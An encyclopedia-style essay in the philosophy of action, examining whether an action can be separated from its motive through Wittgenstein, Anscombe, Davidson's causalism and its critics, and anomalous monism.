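# Whether an agent's action can be separated from its motive

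## What it means to separate an action from its motive

The philosophy of action studies what agents do, as opposed to what happens to them. A woman who walks to a shop is acting, but if she slips on ice on the way, her fall is not an action. People who act usually have a motive, which is whatever moved them to act, such as a wish for bread, a grudge or affection for a friend. In everyday talk, people treat the action and the motive as two things. If one man gives money to a hospital out of pity and another gives the same sum to impress his neighbours, it seems natural to say that they did the same thing from different motives.

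Philosophers have long disputed whether an action can be separated from its motive, and the modern form of the dispute dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Some hold that a motive is a state of the agent that is distinct from the action and causes it. Others hold that the motive is part of what makes the action what it is, so that without it there would be only a moving body, or a different action. They argue mostly over the same few simple examples: an arm going up, a man working a pump, and someone flipping a light switch.

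### Subtracting the movement

An arm can go up without anyone raising it, as when a tickled sleeper's arm jerks upwards. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asked what is left over if he subtracts the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. On the common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as contested, he was asking for an ingredient that the voluntary rising has and the sleeper's jerk lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already proposed one, holding that an action is a movement caused by a desire or an act of will. Many philosophers now give the same kind of answer, with intentions in place of acts of will.

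Wittgenstein considered several candidates for what remains when the arm's going up is subtracted from the act of raising it, and accepted none. One is the feeling in the muscles and joints. He imagines a laboratory subject who, with his eyes shut and an electric current running through him, says he is moving his arm up and down while it lies still. So the feeling can occur without the action. Another candidate is trying, but people usually raise an arm without trying to, and talk of trying fits cases where something makes it difficult. A wish also fails, because someone who raises her arm is not wishing that it would go up. The *Philosophical Investigations* also describes a man who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock. If he reported that the clock struck and his arm then made the movement, one would want to add "lo and behold", but voluntary movement lacks that surprise. Wittgenstein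 also supposes that a particular tickle accompanied every one of his intentions, and asks what would entitle him to call the tickle the intention. He thought it was a mistake to look for an accompaniment.

Philosophers who reject Wittgenstein's subtraction altogether call the view behind it "additive" or "decompositional". On that view, an action consists of two simpler parts, a movement and something mental, and each can be understood without already having the idea of an action. Everything red is coloured, but being red isn't being coloured plus a second ingredient. If raising an arm is related to the arm's going up as being red is related to being coloured, the subtraction has no answer, and its lack of an answer isn't mysterious.

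In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) denies that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature the action has at the time, and she tries to prove this by supposing that there is such a feature. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reconstructs the proof roughly as follows. An action is always intentional under some description, such as "grasping a hammer", so a feature that made it intentional would have to settle that some such description is true of it. But whether a movement amounts to grasping a hammer depends on where the hammer is, and a feature inside the agent has no necessary connection with that. The right feature would accompany the right movement only by chance, so it cannot be what makes the action intentional.

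Speaks doubts that this argument proves as much as Anscombe wanted. He thinks it works against intrinsic physical features of the agent. But suppose that a movement is a wave if and only if an intention to greet someone causes it in the right way. If feature I is that intention, it is no longer obvious that the link between I and waving is accidental. The objection seems fair. Anscombe's argument rules out feelings, twinges and muscle states as the missing feature, but it leaves open whether a state that is already about greeting someone could be that feature.

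### The man at the pump

Anscombe proposed defining intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting. In two other senses, the answer gives evidence or a cause. Speaks illustrates the first with someone who says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and, when asked why, cites the sign. He illustrates the second with the lights going out because a fuse blew. A man who walks out of a lecture because he needs coffee has a reason in Anscombe's sense.

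*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints her main example. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can't be cured. Party chiefs live in the house with their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has worked out that if they die, better men will take power, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

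Anscombe gives the example of a man working a pump, of whom many descriptions are true. His arm is going up and down, his muscles are contracting, his arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking rhythmically. Anscombe sorts through such descriptions by asking why he is doing what they describe. Asked why he is moving his arm, the man will answer that he is pumping. He is pumping to replenish the water supply, and he is replenishing it to poison the people in the house. Anscombe labels these four descriptions, from moving his arm to poisoning the people, A to D. Each one after A is a new description of what he is doing now, and it also gives an intention with which he does what the previous one describes. D gives an intention for the whole series.

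It is less clear how far the series runs. Millgram takes it one step beyond the poisoning, to a change of regime. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the chain of questions often leads into the future, and the change of regime seems to be an example. The man hopes for this change, but it would be odd to say that he is changing the regime before the poison has taken effect.

The question also fails to apply to some descriptions of an action. If someone asks the man why he is beating out that rhythm, he can reply that he was not aware he was doing it, in which case he is not doing it intentionally. Similarly, in another of Anscombe's examples, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank in front of him. Someone who answers "For no particular reason", however,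 accepts that the question applies. She grants that she was acting intentionally and reports that she had no further aim.

Anscombe then alters the story. Suppose the man knows that the water will poison the household but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He moves his arm and the people die, as before. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so on her test he does not poison them intentionally, even though he knows the water will poison them. But she does not rely entirely on his answer, and goes on to ask whether a man can determine what his intentions are simply by saying what they are.

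### The light switch and the burglar

The American philosopher Donald Davidson adopted the idea of an action "under a description", a phrase that comes from Anscombe's book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. In Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man does one thing, which can be described in four ways.

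A man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He flips the switch intentionally, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* trace the difference to what he wanted and believed. He had a favourable attitude to turning on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, a pair that Davidson called a primary reason. He had no such reason for alerting a burglar, since he did not know one was there. "Intentionally" therefore differs from most adverbs. If a man slowly crosses a room, and it is the room in which Napoleon slept, then he slowly crosses the room in which Napoleon slept. With "intentionally", the same kind of substitution can turn a true sentence into a false one. In the Routledge Encyclopedia's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally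 strikes his father.

Alerting the burglar is still something the man at the switch did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. If a person's action causes something, we can usually expand the description of the action to include the result. Davidson concluded that all these descriptions apply to a movement of the body, and that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one of them.

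Davidson noticed a difficulty with the device of calling an event intentional "under a description". Suppose someone deliberately makes himself trip. He does something to cause the trip, and then he trips. The trip itself is involuntary, so presumably it is not intentional under any description. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both events are needed to make it true that he intentionally caused himself to trip, and in that sense both fall under that description. So it is not always obvious which event the words "intentional under this description" refer to. The difficulty does not arise in the switch and pump examples, and most of the later debate takes the device for granted.

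If a man flipped a switch in order to light up the room, "he flipped the switch" describes what he did without giving his reason, while "he lit up the room" describes the same event and includes the reason. The answer to whether the action can be separated from the motive can therefore depend on which words someone happens to use for the action.

### One action or many

Anscombe and Davidson each counted one action in their examples of the pump and the light switch, but Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counted several. For Goldman, an action is an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, such as the property of flipping a switch. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so someone who does both performs two actions at once. The word "by" gives some support to this way of counting, because the man turned on the light by flipping the switch but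 did not flip the switch by turning on the light. It is hard to see how a single action could stand in this one-way relation to itself. Those who count one action can reply that "by" orders descriptions of that action, as Anscombe's series from A to D already does.

Another difficulty troubled Anscombe. If poisoning the household is the same action as pumping, it is unclear when the man does it, since his arm may have stopped long before anyone falls ill. A small change to her book suggests that she was working on how to count actions. In the first printing of 1957, a man guesses that the movement of his hand will "result in" its grasping a hammer. According to Sandis, in *Anscombe's Intentions*, his muscular contractions produce the result instead in the second impression, a year later. Sandis suggests that she may have seen that, on her own view, the hand's movement and the grasping are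 identical, so it is misleading to call one the result of the other.

Davidson speaks of one action with several descriptions. Jennifer Hornsby proposes a tidier vocabulary, in which there is one action and several things done. Mary's flipping of the switch is a single event in which she does two things: she flips the switch and turns on the light.

Much of this disagreement is about how to count actions, but the count affects how surprising some claims about motives are. On Goldman's count, "pumping water" and "poisoning the household" name two actions, and the careless workman and the willing assassin differ in which of their actions are intentional. If both phrases instead describe the same action, each man performs one action, and the two men differ in the descriptions under which it is intentional. Neither way of counting settles whether the motive is part of the action or outside it.

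### Motive, intention and mental cause

This report has so far treated "motive" and "intention" as close in meaning. Anscombe thought that the two words mean nearly the same thing in popular speech, though "motive" is wider, and that philosophers had distinguished them too sharply by treating intentions as aims and motives as causes. Her classification first sets aside mental causes, which are neither motives nor intentions.

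A man who is asked why he knocked a cup off the table says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows this without having to observe himself. His answer explains what happened but doesn't give a reason for knocking the cup over, because he had none. Anscombe called this a mental cause. Gasping at the hiss of a snake is a similar case. In an example from Speaks, a mental image of a book reminds someone that she has left something at home. The image causes her to walk back, but it is not her reason for going.

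Motives proper come in three kinds on her account.

Backward-looking motives point to something that has already happened. Anscombe's main example is revenge, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." A mental cause, such as the face at the window, can also lie in the past, so timing cannot distinguish it from a motive. Anscombe located the difference in the ideas of good and harm. For his brother's death to be his reason for killing, the killer must think of it as an injury and of his own act as a harm in return. The man who jumped when he saw the face at the window did not have to think of it in this way.

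Someone who gives an interpretative motive, which Anscombe also called "motive-in-general", asks the hearer to see the action in a certain light and does not point to any particular event. In "He did it out of friendship", friendship is neither an event that prompted the man to act nor, in most cases, a result he was trying to bring about.

A forward-looking motive is an aim, and so an intention in the ordinary sense, as when the man pumps in order to poison the household. By Anscombe's test, someone cannot claim to do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the second will not happen if he does the first.

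Anscombe admitted that the borders are not always sharp. "I put it down because he told me to" might report a reason or something closer to a reflex, and sometimes there is no point in insisting on one or the other. A more serious uncertainty is how much she meant to deny. She summarizes her argument by stating flatly that a motive is not a cause at all. Speaks thinks the preceding pages establish only that some reasons are not mental causes, a much weaker claim, because many causes are not mental causes in her special sense. For example, a desire for apples could lead someone to go to the kitchen without ever becoming a conscious episode. The desire would then not be a mental cause, but it might still be a cause.

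The three kinds of motive also differ in whether they supply a further description of the action. An aim often does, as when pumping is described as "poisoning the household". Revenge does too, since the killer avenges his brother in killing the man. Friendship usually does not. When a man lends his car out of friendship, naming the friendship doesn't describe anything further that he did. A philosopher who thinks mainly about aims may therefore find it easier to believe that motives are built into actions than one who thinks about friendship, envy or boredom.

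### Four questions

The question of whether an action can be separated from its motive contains several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

1. Could the motive and the action each exist without the other?
2. Can one identify the action without mentioning the motive?
3. Can one judge the action without the motive?
4. Can an observer read the motive off the behaviour?

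A motive can exist without an action, and an action without a motive, because people form intentions they never act on and do things for no particular reason. This leaves open whether this man's poisoning of this household could have occurred, as the same action, without his wish to see the tyrants dead. Causalism, which *Reasons, actions, and the will* defines as the thesis that explaining behaviour by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation by events, normally treats action and motive as distinct, as causes and effects are. Leiter Reports (2011) quotes the philosopher Frederick Stoutland on Davidson's picture, in which beliefs and desires move the fingers, the fingers move the switch, and the switch turns on the light. Causalism's chief rivals deny that the beliefs and desires are a separate first item in a series. Some of them deny this because they take an agent's practical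 knowledge, her knowledge without observation of what she is doing, to be part of the action itself.

Two things can be distinct even if we need the concept of one to identify the other. Identifying a mark in the sand as a footprint requires the concept of a foot, but the foot and the print are two things. Many words for actions similarly require the concept of an intention. Anscombe contrasted "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill", which looks just as simple but covers much more. She held that many descriptions of what human beings bring about are, in form, descriptions of carried-out intentions. If she was right, removing all intention from a report of someone's day would leave very little, but it would not follow that the intentions and the events were the same things.

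Wiseman traces *Intention* to Anscombe's disputes at the time, including her public opposition to Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her pamphlet against the degree, Anscombe argued that killing innocent people as a means to any end is murder, but that attacking a naval dockyard with care, certain that some innocent people will die, need not be. Her judgement depends heavily on intention, because it matters whether the deaths were the chosen means. It depends hardly at all on motive in the wider sense, since the bombing would still have been murder if the motive was to end the war. Anyone who asks whether motives matter in judging actions therefore has to say whether they mean intention or motive in this wider sense.

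Motives are often easy to read from behaviour. Anscombe remarked that a bystander who reports what a man is doing will usually have reported some of his intentions as well, and Wittgenstein offered a cat stalking a bird as the natural expression of an intention. Speaks warns against concluding that intentions therefore depend on behaviour for their existence, since physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, and electrons do not depend on the blips to exist. Observation can also fail to reveal a motive. A man who pumps what he believes is poisoned water into a house because he wants the household dead looks exactly like one who does it only because it is his job. Anscombe's test for aims suggests that one might tell them apart by letting each man learn that the water is clean and seeing whether he keeps pumping.

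## The motive as a cause distinct from the action

If a motive causes an action as a spark causes a fire, the motive and the action are two separate things. Around 1960, many philosophers were convinced that motives do not cause actions in this way. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. They accepted this explanation but denied that it worked by naming a cause of his kneeling. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) described his 1963 paper as a reaction against their doctrine. That paper did more than any other to make causalism the dominant view.

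### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden gave the best-known argument against motives as causes in *Free Action* (1961). He started from a lesson he drew from David Hume, that a cause and its effect must be intelligible apart from each other. Someone can understand what a falling stone is without any idea of the window it is about to break. Melden thought that an act of will was different. In a passage quoted by Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, he held that an act of willing makes sense only as the willing of whatever the person wills. His argument runs as follows:

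1. A cause and its effect must be logically independent of each other.
2. A motive and the action it explains are not logically independent.
3. Therefore, the motive does not cause the action.

Melden wrote about acts of will, but the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out that the argument should apply equally to decisions, desires, motives and reasons.

The second premise is somewhat plausible. Melden's main example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would not count as intentionally signalling unless he wanted or intended to signal. We also can't say what he wanted without mentioning signalling.

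Some philosophers argued that giving a motive only describes the action again. Saying that a man raised his arm to signal describes the movement more fully, but it does not introduce a second event. Since causation requires two events, they concluded that the motive could not be a cause.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causation holds between events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with sunburn. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so nobody can explain the word "sunburn" without mentioning the sun. Yet the exposure to the sun and the burn are separate events, and the first caused the second. If a doctor describes the same burn as "reddened skin on both shoulders", her description no longer implies anything about the sun, but the sun still caused the burn.

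Davidson also made the point more generally. Suppose that A caused B. Then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and we can say that the cause of B caused B. That sentence is trivial, but A still caused B. We can describe any cause this way, so if a logical connection between descriptions ruled out causation, nothing would ever cause anything. Melden's first premise is therefore plausible only as a claim about events, and his second only as a claim about descriptions.

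The point about redescription fails for a similar reason. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* give the example of a patient's pain, which we can describe as "the event caused by the dentist's drilling". The description mentions the drilling, but the pain and the drilling are still two events.

Davidson also doubted that wants and actions were as tightly connected as his opponents supposed. A man can want to turn on the light and never do it. If he does turn it on, he does so at a particular moment and in a particular way, but his want was not that specific. Many other ways of turning on the light would have satisfied him equally well.

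An opponent might try to tie desire more closely to action by defining a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will satisfy it. Wanting would then be related to acting as solubility is to dissolving. If a lump is soluble in water and someone puts it in water, it follows that it dissolves. Davidson answered that a single test defines solubility, whereas desires also show in feelings and in other actions. People also usually know what they want without applying any test to themselves.

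This reply shows that a logical connection and a causal connection are compatible, but it neither shows that motives cause actions nor rules out the logical connection. Von Wright still thought the argument's defenders were substantially right, though he doubted that anyone had yet stated it convincingly. Sandis thinks it is at best difficult to establish that a logical connection excludes a causal one. He finds more promise in the idea that when we give a reason for an action, we explain it by pointing to something other than a causal relation.

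The motive and the action can therefore be two things, as the sun and a sunburn are, even where we need the motive to identify the action. A lamp could produce a burn that looks exactly like a sunburn, but it would not be a sunburn because the sun did not cause it. Similarly, the driver's arm could go up in exactly the same way without the driver signalling.

It is harder to say whether the same action could have had a different motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and effects. This is a test for whether two descriptions pick out one actual event, and it leaves open whether that event could have had different causes. It therefore does not rule out that the man at the pump could have performed that same poisoning without the wish that caused it. Davidson later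 agreed with his teacher W. V. Quine that the criterion was circular.

### What Davidson's opponents held

Davidson's paper opens with a list of opponents that includes Gilbert Ryle, Anscombe, Stuart Hampshire and most contributors to a series edited by R. F. Holland. He later called the series a current of "small red books". Sandis argues that these philosophers were all suspicious of explaining human beings on the model of natural science but disagreed about much else, and that Davidson's attack obscured distinctions worth keeping. It isn't clear that Ryle and Anscombe held all the views Davidson rejected.

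R. S. Peters kept a place for causes in the explanation of behaviour. In *The Concept of Motivation* (1958) he distinguished a man's own reason for doing something, which is the end he has in mind, from the reason why he did it, which brings his case under some law. The two may coincide, as when a desire for tobacco is both Jones's reason for crossing the road and the reason why he crosses it. Peters reserved strictly causal explanations for behaviour that departs from the usual pattern of following rules. He also thought that some explanations mention an end state and give the reason why a man eats without giving his reason for eating.

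In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch compared acting on a reason to following a rule, and held that understanding an action means understanding the norms of the society in which it takes place. A medieval knight, for example, thought of his lady in terms of courtly love. A modern historian cannot think of her as he did, but can learn the norms that made the knight's conduct intelligible. Winch saw this as tracing relations within a way of life, and contrasted it with applying a scientific generalization to an instance.

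Besides arguing against causes, Melden had a positive account of agency. On Sandis's reading, a person who raises her arm makes it true that the event of her raising it occurs, and making this true is not a kind of causing. Suppose a woman puts on rubber gloves because she is about to wash the dishes. If someone asks why the event of her putting on the gloves occurred, an account like Melden's allows the answer that it occurred because she put them on, which doesn't mention the dishes. Sandis concludes that Davidson treated two questions as one and never showed philosophers like Peters why the agent's own reason must also be a cause.

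The distinction between the two questions is fair, but it does not solve the problem. The woman might also have wanted to protect her hands from the cold, and we would still need to know what made the dishes her reason. Sandis himself accepts that those who reject causalism need to explain this.

### Two theses about primary reasons

To "rationalize" an action now usually means to make up a respectable excuse for it. Davidson used the word differently, for explaining an action by giving the agent's real reason. He defended two theses:

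1. Whatever kind of reason someone has for an action, we understand how it rationalizes the action if and only if we can work out, at least roughly, a primary reason behind it.
2. That primary reason causes the action.

Davidson held that an agent's primary reason for performing an action under a certain description must consist of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property. The man at the switch therefore had a primary reason for flipping it but none for alerting the prowler.

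Davidson used "favourable attitude" very broadly, to cover desires, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, lifelong traits and passing fancies. The agent need not think the action worth doing. In Davidson's example, a man might have an urge all his life to drink a can of paint and one day give in to it without ever believing it was a good idea.

The first thesis covers many things we ordinarily call motives. Someone who poisons a rival out of jealousy wants to harm the rival or end his own agony, and believes that the poison will do so. If we learn only that a man cheated his son from greed, we don't know his exact primary reason, but we know that he had one and roughly what it was like. Ryle analysed boasting from vanity as an instance of a habit of seizing every chance to win admiration. Critics objected that a man may boast from vanity just once. Davidson noted that even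 this man wants admiration and believes that boasting will win it.

Friendship fits Davidson's scheme less well. A man who lends his car out of friendship presumably wants to help and believes that lending the car will help, but a kind stranger could have the same want and belief. Davidson would probably reply that a fuller account of the attitude would show the difference. Similarly, he said that if James goes to church to please his mother, we need to know more to tell whether James enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty.

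One objection to the second thesis was that attitudes and beliefs are states, while causes are events. Davidson answered that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have set off the collapse, but for actions such an event is often easy to find, as when a driver notices that his turn is coming up and then signals. Melden had asked for a mental event that occurs in all cases in which a man intentionally raises his arm, and only in those. Davidson admitted that no one could produce one, just as no one can produce a cause shared by all bridge failures and unique to them.

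Melden also feared that if desires caused our actions, we would be helpless victims of what went on inside us. Davidson thought this fear came from assuming that every cause needs an agent. On that assumption, if I caused my action, I seem to need a further act by which I caused it, and so on without end, and if I did not cause it, I seem to be a victim. But some causes have no agent, including the wants and beliefs that make an action free and intentional.

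Davidson did not claim that his two conditions were enough for acting on a reason, because a desire can also cause a matching movement through a freak chain of events. He also assumed that reasons are states of mind, although agents usually cite facts when they give their reasons.

### Two reasons for visiting the barber

Causalists insist on causes even when a suitable want and belief already make an action reasonable. Sandis shows that Davidson took part of the reason from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who held that we can show an action was the rational thing to do without explaining why anyone did it.

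In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus the Barber. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, makes it reasonable for him to go, but suppose he goes only because he wants a haircut. Davidson held that this is true because the desire for a haircut and the belief that Gus could provide one caused him to go, while the other desire and belief did not. The demand that non-causal theories find another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had became known as Davidson's challenge.

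Placing an action in a wider pattern can show that the agent had a reason for it, but not that he acted on that reason. Davidson's driver is approaching a turn, knows that he should signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he raised his arm to wave to a friend.

People can be wrong about which of their reasons they acted on. In Davidson's example, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain, but also wants him out of the way. She may believe that she acted from mercy and be mistaken. Davidson used the example against philosophers who argued that reasons can't be causes because people know their reasons infallibly and without observation, and no one could know a cause that way. He agreed that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but didn't think this prevented reasons from being causes. The lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions,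 Reasons, and Causes"* object that this doesn't explain how anyone could know a causal relation without evidence.

The challenge supports causalism only as long as no one can meet it in another way. It also supports different versions of causalism to different degrees, as Capraru shows in *Why are people often rational?* by separating three views. Basic causalism holds that the reasons for which we act cause our actions. Essential causalism adds that causing our actions is what makes these reasons the ones for which we act. Conceptual causalism holds that causation is part of our concept of acting for a reason. Someone could accept that Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go and still deny that causing him to go made it his reason.

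Carl Ginet thinks an intention that accompanies an action can determine which motive the agent acts from. Larry goes for the haircut if, as he goes, he intends to get a haircut by going, whether or not that intention causes him to go. Ginet rejects causalism only for free actions. Capraru thinks Ginet's view meets Davidson's challenge rather easily.

The philosophers Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro suggest instead that the reason that explains an action is the one that makes the most sense of it. This seems less successful, because people who put off important work or drink too much often act on a poor reason while having a much better one to do otherwise. As Capraru objects, always picking the reason that makes the most sense will make them look more rational than they are.

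### Purposes instead of causes

George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that we explain an action by its goal, and that this kind of explanation, called teleological, doesn't reduce to causal explanation. For example, Larry went to Gus in order to get a haircut, not cream soda, even though he also wanted cream soda.

Guido Löhrer and Sehon use counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different, to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from other reasons the agent had. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. She would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy, but she would have eaten it if it had been healthy but not delicious, so she eats it because it is healthy. Similarly, Larry would have stayed at home if he had not wanted a haircut, but he would still have gone out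 if Gus had run out of cream soda, so he goes for the haircut. On this view, such counterfactuals hold because of the purposive structure of the action, not because mental states cause movements.

Causalists reply that something causal must make such counterfactuals true. If the fuse had not blown, the lights would have stayed on, and this is true because of how the current and the fuse affect the lights. Similarly, if Larry would have stayed at home without his desire for a haircut, it is natural to think that the desire helped cause him to go out. Some philosophers go further and hold that causation consists in counterfactual dependence. If they are right, the counterfactuals about Larry and Mary already describe causal relations, even if the teleologist calls them something else.

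Wilson takes it to be a fundamental fact about agency, with no further explanation, that people do not even try to do something unless they think it might promote an objective they have. Capraru replies that this covers only half of what needs explaining, because it is also true that if people had a strong enough reason to do something they are not doing, they would probably do it. This second fact cannot be true by definition, since people procrastinate, and it does not look fundamental either. Someone who has slept badly may eat a whole pie that she had meant to share with her guests, then behave sensibly the next day because she has slept. If sleep can explain why she acts on her better reasons, her acting on them can't be fundamental.

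The counterfactual test also gives wrong answers when an agent has a backup reason. In Capraru's example, a shopper goes to the supermarket because avocados are on discount every Thursday. He is also running out of yogurt but never thinks of it. If he had learned that there was no discount that day, he would have looked at his checklist, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So he would have gone without the discount, even though it was his reason for going. Capraru uses the example against a related theory by Megan Fritts, but it seems to work equally well against the counterfactual test.

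A teleologist could answer that the counterfactuals are only evidence of a person's purpose, and that the purpose determines what the reason was. This avoids the counterexample, but it leaves the teleologist with very little to say about what it is for Larry to go for the haircut and not for the soda. A simple counterfactual theory of causation has the same trouble with backup causes, so neither teleologists nor causalists can rely on a plain test of what would have happened otherwise.

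### Why people often do what they have reason to do

Capraru thinks that the opponents of causalism have met Davidson's original challenge, and replaces it with one about people's behaviour in general. Other things being equal, people are more likely to do something if they have a reason to do it. For example, people who want haircuts go to barbers' shops more often than people who don't. We should expect this if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if reasons have no influence on what people do.

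The rival accounts would still need to explain why actions so often agree with motives. Ginet holds that an intention only has to accompany a free action, which leaves open why people so regularly perform the actions that will satisfy their desires. The same question arises for any account on which purposes do not cause actions. Capraru suggests the correlation is easy to miss because it is so familiar, and compares it to the movement of animals, which few children think to ask about even though they ask how cars move.

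One possible answer is that some third thing, perhaps a process that psychologists have yet to discover, causes first the reason and then the action. Capraru admits that such a process, if found, would explain the correlation. Another answer is that intentions or purposes, which people form in the light of their reasons, cause actions. But "in the light of" is a metaphor. If it means that the reasons cause the intentions, then the reasons also help to cause the actions, which is the causalist view.

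Sehon accepts that each piece of purposeful behaviour has a causal story behind it, but thinks these stories share nothing that physical science could identify. Capraru replies that they might share something at the level of cognitive science. Natural selection also takes very different physical forms in different organisms, and biologists do not conclude that adaptation has no causal explanation.

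Capraru's argument is strongest as a defence of basic causalism, and he claims only that it shifts the burden of proof. His further argument, for essential causalism, seems weaker. He argues that if reasons cause our actions but something else makes them the reasons we act on, we would also need to explain why that something else is present whenever the causation is. But a thing can require a condition without consisting in it. In many places a will is valid only if the testator has signed it, but the signature is not what makes the document a will rather than a lease. Acting for a purpose might likewise require causation without consisting in it, which would explain why the two occur together. Capraru does not defend conceptual causalism and says he does not know whether it is true.

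### Causes without strict laws

Hume also held that similar causes regularly have similar effects, which gave critics of causalism a further argument. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when we say a man handed over his money because someone threatened him, we do not imply that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Explanations by reasons therefore seem to involve no laws, and so no causes.

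Some philosophers responded that we have rough laws about reasons and actions, which we could in principle improve. Davidson rejected this response because a desire that looks in hindsight like the reason for an action was often one consideration among many at the time. To predict what someone will do, we would have to weigh all her desires and beliefs against one another, and we can't do that by refining a rule about a single desire.

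Davidson thought the critics had misread what Hume's principle requires. The principle could mean that whenever A causes B, there is a law that uses the same words we used to describe A and B, or only that there is a law that covers them under some description. Davidson accepted the second reading. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Similarly, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, no one would look for a law about events on page 5 and events on page 13. A precise law would probably not mention hurricanes and catastrophes either.

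Davidson later argued that there could be no strict laws about events described in mental terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his example, the truism that a man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he has the chance and no other desire overrides. A law about how fast bodies fall in a vacuum also has a condition, but we can tell in advance whether it holds, and we know what allowance to make if it doesn't. We can't do this for overriding desires. To find out what a man wants, we have to consider his other beliefs and desires, and often we have to see what he does. We also have to interpret him as reasonably coherent, since otherwise we could not credit him with beliefs and desires.

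The same considerations count against strict laws connecting mental states with brain states. If there were such a law, a physical measurement could establish that a woman had a certain belief, even if that belief made no sense alongside everything else she thought and did. Physics doesn't require a person's states to be reasonable in light of one another, but Davidson thought that nothing could count as a belief without that requirement. He allowed that someone might by luck find a true generalization linking the mental and the physical, but denied that it would be a law. Similarly, if all the red things in a room happen to be edible, it doesn't follow that a green book would be edible if it were red.

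These claims led Davidson to the view he called anomalous monism:

1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental events.
2. If one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events under some description.
3. No strict law covers events under a mental description.
4. Therefore, mental events that cause or result from physical events also have physical descriptions, and so are physical events.

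The last step assumes that the strict laws are physical ones. The view is a monism because it recognizes only one kind of event, and it is anomalous because no strict laws hold for mental events as such. When Larry suddenly wants a haircut, the onset of his desire is also a physical event, and a physical law connects that event with the movement of his legs, though no strict law connects wanting haircuts with going to barbers.

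Many critics thought that this left the mental with no causal role. Murray (1995), in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?*, says the theory gave rise to a "small industry" of criticism, including work by Ted Honderich, Ernest Sosa and Jaegwon Kim. Davidson's own example illustrates the worry. The hurricane reported on page 5 caused the catastrophe, but the page number did not contribute to the damage. If only physical laws connect Larry's desire with his movements, the fact that it was a desire for a haircut may have been just as irrelevant.

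Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes" (1993), but his earlier work already suggests a reply. If causation holds between events however we describe them, then the desire caused the walk, and since the desire was a mental event, a mental event had a physical effect. This is correct, but the critics did not deny that the event had effects. They asked whether its being that desire made any difference to those effects. We can ask the same about the page number on which a newspaper reported the hurricane, without denying that the hurricane did damage.

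Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, traces the difficulty to Davidson's 1963 paper. Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason justifies an action through the logical relations between the descriptions of the two, and then added causation as a separate condition. Because the two conditions are independent, the content of a desire can justify an action without helping to cause it.

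Moya proposes that causation is part of justification. He compares acting on a reason to drawing a conclusion. A set of premises may logically imply a conclusion, but a person who draws it is justified only if she does so because she sees that it follows. Similarly, Larry's desire for a haircut justifies his walk to Gus only if he goes because he sees that going there is a way to get one. If the content of his desire plays no part in causing the walk, the walk is not justified, so no one can consistently believe both that some actions are rational and that mental content has no causal role.

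This makes the critics' conclusion harder to accept, but it doesn't explain how content can make a difference if all the strict laws are physical. A causalist might do better to deny that only strict laws can show which features of a cause matter. There is probably no strict law about rocks, windows or hardness, yet the rock's hardness mattered to the breaking of the window, while its colour did not. In the same way, the fact that Larry's desire was for a haircut might matter to where he went.

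## Whether an agent's reasons are states of mind or facts

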